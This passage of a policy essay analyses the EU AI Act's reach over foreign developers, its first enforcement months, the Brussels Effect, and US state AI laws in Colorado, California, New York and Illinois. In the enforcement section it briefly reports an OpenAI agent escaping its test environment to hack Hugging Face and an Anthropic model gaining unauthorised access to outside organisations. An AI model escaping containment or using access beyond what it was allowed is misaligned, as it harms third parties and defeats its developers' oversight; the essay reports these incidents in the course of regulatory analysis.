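X promised to restrict Grok's images only in places where they were illegal, but rules about training or testing a model are much harder to follow in one market alone. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains such rules. Many European politicians hoped companies and governments elsewhere would adopt them, as happened with parts of the GDPR. Scholars call this spread of EU rules the Brussels Effect. It is de facto when companies voluntarily apply the rules outside Europe, and de jure when other countries copy them into their own law. So far the AI Act has produced a little of both, but less than its supporters expected.

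### How the Act reaches developers abroad

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. A system is a product, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants, and is often built on another developer's model.

A developer based anywhere in the world must follow the AI Act's rules on models if it places a model on the EU market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Selling access over the internet counts, and so does offering the weights for download. The hypothetical Californian developer with servers in Ireland is covered because it has European customers, and it would still be covered if it moved the servers to Texas.

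The Act also applies to foreign providers and users of an AI system if its output "is used in the Union", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*. The European Commission's *Recital 22* gives the example of a company in the EU that hires a contractor abroad, sends it data and gets back the results of a high-risk system that nobody ever offered in Europe. Without the output rule, European companies could avoid the Act by outsourcing. Bartylla points out in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that the rule applies only to systems, not to general-purpose models. A developer that keeps a model out of Europe therefore does not take on the Act's duties for general-purpose models just because someone in Berlin reads a report written with it.

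A foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The law firm Freshfields describes this role as new under the Act. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the regulator's questions. Developers of free, open-weight models don't need a representative unless the model is among the most capable. The requirement gives officials a contact in the EU, which they lacked with DeepSeek, but the representative may hold none of the developer's money.

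National regulators cannot compete over the rules for general-purpose AI models. The provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over them, which it exercises through its AI Office. A provider therefore cannot argue, as OpenAI did in Rome, that its case belongs to another country's authority, and opening a subsidiary in Dublin does not change the regulator.

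The AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, along with AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Grok appears to qualify on both grounds. National authorities supervise most other systems, and many were slow to prepare. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was.

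### Duties, fines and dates

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Because the most capable models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk, their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

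Most large developers show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes its measures. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework that sorts risks into tiers and states in advance which ones it will accept. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. If a model's risk proves unacceptable, the developer must hold the model back or withdraw it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also give independent evaluators access. A foreign company that wants European customers can decline to follow the Code, although the overview implies otherwise in places, but it must then satisfy the Act some other way.

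The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Fines for prohibited practices, such as manipulative systems, can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million.

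In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying. Those rules cover uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibited practices |
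| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce the model duties; chatbots must identify themselves and deepfakes need labels |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on nudification systems; machine-readable marks in output from systems already on the market before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, delayed from August 2026 |
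| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, delayed from August 2027 |

The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the Omnibus's main changes, so the developers of the biggest models gained little from the delay.

### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Those powers range from demanding documents and testing the model to ordering safeguards, imposing fines and removing the model from the market.

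After two incidents, talking soon looked insufficient. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

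The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected developers to have already worked out whether their models fell into the higher-risk group, prepared the documents and appointed a representative. His firm represents developers in the EU, so he saw the change of tone directly, but he also stands to gain if more of them need that service. The Office asked the most advanced developers about the theft of models, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of customers' use. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of these companies had not published the training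 summary. A company that ignores the first request gets a second one, and can then be fined for not responding.

The Commission's language became sharper in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this threat new in connection with specific incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the hacks. The AI Office found the documents inadequate and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed since. By early December it had announced no fines or restrictions on any model.

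Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers the hacks, and the answer is uncertain. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so lawyers quoted in the press argue that it does not cover a model under test. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but nobody at OpenAI planned to test the agent on Hugging Face, so that exclusion may not apply. The Commission has a better argument if the company already sells the model, or a closely related one, in Europe. The duty to assess and reduce risks then continues throughout the model's life, and an escape during testing is good evidence of a risk. The lawyers' reading seems stronger for a model that the company has never offered in Europe and may never offer there. This gap will matter more if developers keep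 their most capable models for internal use.

### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels Effect" in a 2012 article and expanded the theory in a 2020 book to explain why companies follow EU rules on chemicals, food or privacy in countries where the EU has no authority. She argues that this can happen without treaties or threats if five conditions hold. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate it and stricter rules than other places. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily leave the EU. Finally, the company must find it impractical to make a separate version for Europe. If it can split production cheaply, it will follow EU rules only in the EU.

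The EU's market of about 450 million mostly wealthy people easily meets the size condition, and the cost structure of AI models gives developers another reason to stay. A developer pays most of the training cost before it has any customers, and leaving Europe saves none of that money. Even a heavily regulated market is therefore worth serving as long as the revenue covers the cost of running the model and complying with the law.

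Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. Bradford uses the term for both the expertise to write and apply rules and the power to punish those who break them. The EU has that power in law, and it is stronger than the Italian authority's power over Clearview because a developer that sells in Europe can lose those sales. Expertise is scarcer. The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An earlier count in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) put 40 people on safety work. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises them. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Since 10 August the Commission has had detailed rules on how developers must give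 its evaluators access to a model, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But campaign groups and researchers object, in an open letter to EU leaders summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

The early struggle over Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities worried European officials, shows why formal powers matter. In spring 2026, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier saying that the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect. Anthropic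 did offer the cybersecurity agency access.

Whether the EU has the strictest rules depends on the rule. Its requirements for public summaries of training data are the most demanding anywhere, but California has had a law on safety frameworks comparable to the EU's since January 2026. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are the most elaborate in the world, but the Omnibus postponed them, so they don't yet bind anyone.

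Bradford's fourth condition is that the rules target something that cannot easily move abroad, such as consumers rather than capital. A bank can move a share trade from Paris to New York to avoid a European rule, but a company cannot move European consumers. The AI Act meets this condition because its model duties depend on where the model is sold. A developer that moves its training from France to Texas has the same duties if it still sells the model in the EU.

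Models divide into European and other versions more easily at some stages than at others, so the last condition has no single answer.

| Stage | Cost of a separate European version | Likely spread of an EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Very high: a second training run, or at least separate later training | Strong |
| Safety testing | Test results hold for the same model anywhere, but safeguards can differ by country | Strong for testing, moderate for safeguards |
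| Documentation | Low: a confidential file for one regulator | Strong only where the document must be public |
| Product features | Low: a check of the user's location | Weak |

If a developer removes a European publisher's articles from its training data, the model that people use in Brazil is trained without them too. A model's dangerous capabilities are also the same everywhere. If a test in London shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the company knows this about the model it sells in Chicago. It could still filter requests from Europe more strictly than requests from elsewhere. A product feature such as photo editing is the easiest thing to switch off in one country.

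### A forecast from 2022

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to AI while the Act was still a proposal. They replaced Bradford's condition that the target of regulation cannot leave the jurisdiction with the question of whether Europeans still buy a product if compliance makes it more expensive or worse. They also described the cost of separate versions more closely. It is highest under what they call early forking, when a developer must change something fundamental at the start and then maintain two products side by side.

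They tentatively predicted both a de facto and a de jure effect for parts of the Act. They thought the de facto effect most likely for some high-risk products, including medical devices, certain legal software and systems for managing workers. High-risk products made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected less of an effect for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. Nobody can check this part of their forecast, the most detailed, yet because the EU has delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, to August 2028.

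Siegmann and Anderljung noted that lawmakers might add rules for general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models, which the 2021 proposal did not treat as high-risk. They also noted that developers of these models might want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. Lawmakers did add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

They saw only a modest chance that the duty to label AI-generated content would lead companies to show labels outside the EU. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have now signed a separate EU code on labelling. OpenAI marks its output with attached records of origin and hidden watermarks. The EU cannot take much of the credit for this, because OpenAI began adding such records to images in early 2024, more than two years before the duty applied, and China and South Korea now require labels as well.

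Siegmann and Anderljung also thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter legislation than the EU, and Congress has not done so. They expected China to be more likely than the United States to imitate the EU, but China has mostly written its own rules, many of them before the AI Act was final.

### Who signed the Code

When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, most leading Western developers had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other big Chinese developers were not on the list.

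Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* suggests that the Office's first months would determine whether developers took the Code seriously or saw it as a voluntary gesture. Signing meant little change for companies that already did much of what the Code requires. Meta refused to sign despite having several hundred million users in Europe, and thought it could comply with the law in its own way. Developers of open-weight models stand to lose less revenue in Europe because people can run the models without the developers' involvement.

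### What the law changed and what companies already did

The safety frameworks look at first like a clear case of the Brussels Effect. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have one, and none is limited to Europe. Their thresholds are based on what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and that does not depend on where the customer is.

But the frameworks are older than the Code. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would write such frameworks. Meta was one of them and published its framework in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the Code. The Code's drafters drew on what companies were already doing, so in this respect Californian companies influenced the EU at least as much as the EU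 influenced them.

A defender of the theory could reply that companies adopt voluntary rules because they see binding ones coming. The EU had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and a company with its own framework was better placed to shape the final text. That probably played some part, but it is hard to separate from other influences, including worried employees, the summits and pressure from the British and American governments.

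The Code adds only deadlines, an unredacted copy for a regulator, access for outside evaluators, and a requirement that a company explain itself to the AI Office if it drops its framework. A company may loosen a voluntary policy when a competitor pulls ahead. A signatory to the Code may do so too, but it must then show that it still complies with the Act. If these duties prevent such loosening, users outside Europe benefit because the framework covers the same model everywhere, though nobody has yet documented a case.

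The summary of training data is a better test, since it is public, the EU requires it in a standard form, and developers had been disclosing less about their data before the law. Companies have followed this rule poorly, both in Europe and elsewhere, although it is the one most clearly caused by the EU. Many published sketchy summaries or none, and the AI Office did not send its requests to more than 30 companies until a year after the duty began. The Future of Life Institute notes that developers of models released before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply.

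### Products kept out of Europe

Companies have another choice, which Bradford's theory treats as unattractive. They can hold a product back from the EU.

| Company | What it withheld | Law it blamed or faced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Bard chatbot, 2023 | GDPR | Launched in the EU after about four months |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence features on iPhones, 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Arrived in April 2025 |
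| Meta | Licence for Llama models that process images, from 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation, chiefly privacy law | Exclusion repeated for Llama 4 in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Sora video generator, December 2024 | Gave no specific law | Arrived in February 2025 |
| Tencent | Licence for several Hunyuan models | Gave no specific law | Also excludes Britain and South Korea |

The Digital Markets Act, which Apple blamed, requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to competitors and has little to do with AI. Most of the delays began before the AI Act's duties on models applied, and none of the companies gave that Act as the main reason. Critics who blame the AI Act for products missing from Europe are therefore mostly blaming the wrong law, although a company weighing several sets of rules at once may not consider each one separately.

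The delays also support part of Bradford's theory. Apple, Google and OpenAI all brought their delayed products to Europe within a year, which suggests that the market was too valuable to leave. Meta, by contrast, could exclude Europe by adding a sentence to its licence, without retraining the model, so separating the European market cost it almost nothing. The exclusion applied to people living in the EU and companies based there if they wanted to use the model directly, but not if they only used a product that contained it.

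Such a clause does more to shift the legal duties to other companies than to keep the model out of the EU. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. A start-up in Lisbon could then have to give the AI Office documents about a training run it took no part in. As with DeepSeek's weights, nothing physically prevents someone in Lisbon from downloading the files.

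### Copies and refusals

South Korea has come closest to following the EU. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI, requires labels on generated content and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. But its penalties are much lighter than the EU's, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, also ranks systems by risk, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024.

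Other countries have not followed the EU's approach. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the next government did not revive it. Japan chose a law without penalties, so its officials could only make requests and give advice when Grok's images spread. Britain has no general AI law. In the United States, Colorado adopted a law in 2024 with a high-risk category like the EU's, but the federal government has opposed such rules both at home and abroad.

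This record is weaker than that of the GDPR, which served as a model for laws from Brazil to Thailand. One reason may be that countries could watch the GDPR operate before copying it. None of the AI Act's duties had begun to apply when South Korea's parliament passed its law in December 2024 or when Canada's bill died the next month, so legislators there had no results to look at. Legislators considering AI laws now can also see that the EU postponed the central part of the Act before it began to apply.

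Governments can also cooperate through a treaty. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. The convention binds the states that ratify it, and each decides whether to apply its principles to private companies or deal with them through other measures. The convention itself places no duties on developers and gives regulators no power to fine anyone. It enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, it had more than a dozen signatories and no ratifications.

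### Pressure from Washington

The Brussels Effect is supposed to spread European rules through markets, without other governments having to agree. The second Trump administration has tried to deter European regulation with trade threats and entry bans. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and ten days later a presidential memorandum threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September for abuses in its advertising business, Donald Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed EU platform rules, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which soon afterwards estimated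 the number of sexualised images Grok had produced.

EU leaders answered that their laws were not up for negotiation, and a trade statement in August 2025 did not commit them to changing the AI Act. But three months later the Commission proposed the Omnibus. American pressure may have helped, but European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were not ready. If Washington wanted to protect American developers, the result fit that aim poorly, because the delay mostly helps companies that build or use high-risk systems, many of them European, while the duties for the largest models, most of which are American, took effect on schedule.

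The pressure could still influence how aggressively the AI Office enforces the Act. Recalling a leading American model would have political as well as legal consequences. So far the Commission has sent questions, and the open letter urges it to use the remaining enforcement steps, up to fines and removal from the market.

Since the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026, the EU has been seeking a global agreement again. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening to work with Congress, although she expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents like the Hugging Face attack cross borders and will probably happen again.

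## Colorado, California and the federal challenge to state AI laws

The Trump administration has opposed AI rules from American states as well as from Brussels. Its legal position is stronger against the states, because federal law overrides state law. But only Congress can pass a statute that displaces state AI rules in general, and Congress had not done so by early December 2026. The administration has relied instead on an executive order, a lawsuit, funding conditions and persuasion. Colorado rewrote its AI law while fighting a suit that the Justice Department had joined, and no court decided whether the original law was valid. California's law on the most powerful models is in force, and legislators in New York and Illinois have passed similar ones.

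### How a state law can fall

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. It also gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Judges have long inferred from that power a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even where Congress has not acted. Other parts of the Constitution protect speech, equal treatment and fair notice.

| Ground | What a court asks | Invented example |
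|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | Did Congress say that states may not regulate this? | A statute bars state rules on AI training |
| Field preemption | Does federal regulation leave no room for state rules? | A federal agency licenses every powerful model in detail |
| Conflict preemption | Does the state law make it impossible to obey federal law, or obstruct its purpose? | A state demands publication of test results that a federal statute keeps secret |
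| Dormant Commerce Clause | Does the law favour local firms, or burden trade between states far more than it helps residents? | A state taxes only chatbots made elsewhere |
| Free speech | Does the law restrict or compel speech without enough justification? | A state dictates a chatbot's answers about abortion |
| Equal protection | Does the law treat people differently by race or sex without enough justification? | A state sets racial quotas for automated hiring |
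| Due process | Can people tell what the law forbids? | A state bans "bad" algorithms |

A state law is preempted only if a valid federal law displaces it. Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so a developer cannot plausibly argue that federal rules occupy the field. It could still find a conflict between a state AI law and an older federal statute, but courts usually presume that Congress did not mean to displace state powers over health, safety and consumer protection unless it made that purpose clear.

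Internet companies once seemed to have a better chance of challenging state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause. In 1999 the federal appeals court that covers Colorado ruled against a New Mexico internet law, partly because the internet, like the railways, needed consistent national rules. The Supreme Court made such arguments much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Producers said they could not easily trace which cuts would end up in California, so they might have to change their farms across the country.

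The court threw out the challenge. It rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large practical effects on business in other states. It left open a claim against a law that directly regulates transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state that passed it.

Most of the justices also kept the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a burden is unconstitutional if it is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name, which would have required building a $200,000 plant. The pork producers' challenge failed under this test. Their problem was much like that of an AI developer that sells one model nationwide and cannot cheaply train another for a single state.

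### What the president can do alone

On 11 December 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. An executive order directs federal officials. It cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from following one unless a statute gives the president power over the subject, and no AI statute does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this objection to each federal move since then. He is right about the law, although the order gave officials several ways to pressure states to drop their rules.

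The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Because the order itself gives the task force no argument it could use in court, the task force has to persuade a judge on constitutional or statutory grounds, like any other challenger.

The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from the federal broadband programme after states have paid for building networks. A state could lose this money even if a court upheld its AI law. But the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending, and an agency needs authority from Congress to add a condition. A state that lost broadband money over a hiring-algorithm law would have a good case on both points.

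On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement that offered another theory. Under the draft, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the proposal. Courts also need not accept an agency's opinion about preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its drug labels displaced state injury suits.

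Persuasion worked faster in Utah. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Republican senate leaders that it opposed a bill by Republican representative Doug Fiefia that would have required large AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. The bill did not become law. No judge can review that kind of pressure, because the legislature chose not to act.

### xAI's six claims

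Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad American law on the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending, housing and medical care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age and other protected traits. They also had to document the risks, publish a summary of how they managed them and tell the attorney general about discrimination they discovered. Businesses that used the systems had to assess their impact. Each violation could cost $20,000.

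xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, nearly three months before the law was due to take effect. American courts allow such early suits against state officials when a company has a credible fear of enforcement. 4chan could not use the same route against Ofcom, because a foreign government's regulator has immunity. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) made six claims, and none of them was preemption.

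The main free-speech claim was that Colorado would force xAI to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views. The law exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and xAI argued that this favoured one side of a political debate. NetChoice, a technology industry group, described every stage of AI development as protected editorial judgment. That description seems too broad, because an employer cannot defend a discriminatory rejection by arguing that the rejection letter is speech, and Colorado could say that it was regulating decisions about jobs and loans. The free-speech claim is stronger for a developer that sells a general chatbot and would have to alter the chatbot's answers because of how a customer might use them.

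In a separate speech claim, xAI challenged the required disclosures. Judges are more lenient towards rules that require a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. xAI argued that a report on discrimination is neither plain nor uncontroversial, because people disagree about what discrimination is. It has used a similar argument against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge there refused to block that law, but IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that the pending appeal could still weaken transparency laws across the country.

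The third claim was that the law reached beyond Colorado. It protected Colorado residents without requiring that the resident, the decision or the AI system be in the state. In xAI's example, a Coloradan visits a clinic in another state, the clinic uses Grok for a medical decision, and xAI becomes liable in Colorado. The example shows careless drafting, but it doesn't show that the whole law was invalid, because xAI admits that it has many registered users and some business customers in Colorado. A court could block the law's use in the clinic case and still let it apply to a lender in Denver.

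Under the *Pike* test, xAI argued that it might have to retrain Grok and change its products nationwide for a speculative local benefit. This argument was probably one of its weaker ones after the pork case. Colorado also wasn't sheltering local competitors, since xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

The fifth claim was that the law was too vague. xAI asked, for instance, how far back "historical discrimination" goes and whether it includes the treatment of Irish immigrants in the nineteenth century. This objection had some force, though the attorney general could have answered part of it by issuing detailed rules.

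The federal government joined the case over the last claim, equal protection. The Justice Department moved to intervene on 24 April, and the court agreed the same day. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the United States has a right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important, according to the court's order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department (2026) argued that a duty to prevent unintentional disparities would push companies to adjust results by race and sex, and that the diversity exemption openly permitted discrimination.

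Both arguments have good replies. Federal employment law has treated some unintentional disparities as illegal since the 1970s, and Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" effects. The exemption allowed companies to widen a pool of applicants but did not require it. Still, the Supreme Court has become much more hostile to racial preferences since its 2023 decision on university admissions, so Colorado could not be confident of winning.

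The federal case was therefore about civil rights rather than national control of AI. If a state AI law has no provision on discrimination, the Justice Department cannot use this right to intervene and needs another legal basis for going to court.

### Colorado's law changes before any ruling

Colorado soon joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case, and the magistrate judge agreed on 27 April in *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026). The order bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI to block the law. xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The order also covers any replacement law that legislators passed in the same session.

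Legislators then passed Senate Bill 26-189 by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The law repealed the 2024 provisions before they applied and dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

The new law focuses on disclosure. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses must tell people that they use the technology and explain its role after a bad outcome, such as a rejected loan. People can then ask to correct inaccurate data. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements.

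The lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the decision to rewrite the law. Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the original, and within weeks he and Weiser promised to revise it. In August 2025 legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a working group of businesses, experts and consumer advocates proposed a replacement in March 2026, a month before xAI sued. Local businesses and the governor already wanted a narrower law. The suit gave everyone a reason to finish before the session ended, and by replacing the law the state avoided the risk of losing in court.

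The case remains open, and the judge has not ruled on any of the six claims. The docket, last updated in mid-November, showed no request from xAI to block the new law. National Law Review argues that the rewrite makes many of the claims moot. This is clearest for the equal protection claim, because the rewrite removed the discrimination duty and its exemption. xAI could amend its complaint to challenge the new disclosure requirements or the law's territorial reach, but it would have fewer grounds than before.

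The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but enforcement may not begin then. The court's order pausing enforcement covers the new law and does not limit the protection to xAI, so on its wording the attorney general cannot yet enforce the law against anyone. Colorado had apparently not adopted final rules by early December, and xAI's deadline starts only when it adopts them.

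Businesses are not counting on a long pause in enforcement. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year to comply after the rules are final. The attorney general's staff had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which the Chamber found too vague to plan around.

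xAI's other recent challenge to a state suggests that early suits don't always work. On 27 July 2026 it sued Minnesota over a ban on nudification technology, five days before the ban took effect, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The judge refused to block the law mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

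### California's law for the largest developers

California's Senate Bill 53 regulates how companies manage catastrophic risk from AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

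The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most duties fall on companies that develop such models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must tell California's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees from retaliation for reporting serious dangers.

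Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. It is unclear how far the EU AI Act applies to a model that never reaches the market, so California may learn about dangers that EU regulators do not. Most of these developers also have their headquarters in California, so the state can collect penalties from them without a foreign court, and they would find it hard to argue that they have no connection with it.

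California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the threshold. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of annual revenue. For the largest developers, a Californian fine would matter mainly because of bad publicity.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its legislature passed the bill in June 2025, before California finished its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after Trump's order, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's model. The amended law applies from January 2027 and uses the same $500 million threshold. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, had said it revived ideas from the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the final text also draws heavily on SB 53. This borrowing between American states is a smaller-scale version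 of the de jure Brussels Effect.

Illinois legislators passed a third version shortly before June 2026. Its main addition is a requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Under California's law, large developers must say how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire auditors.

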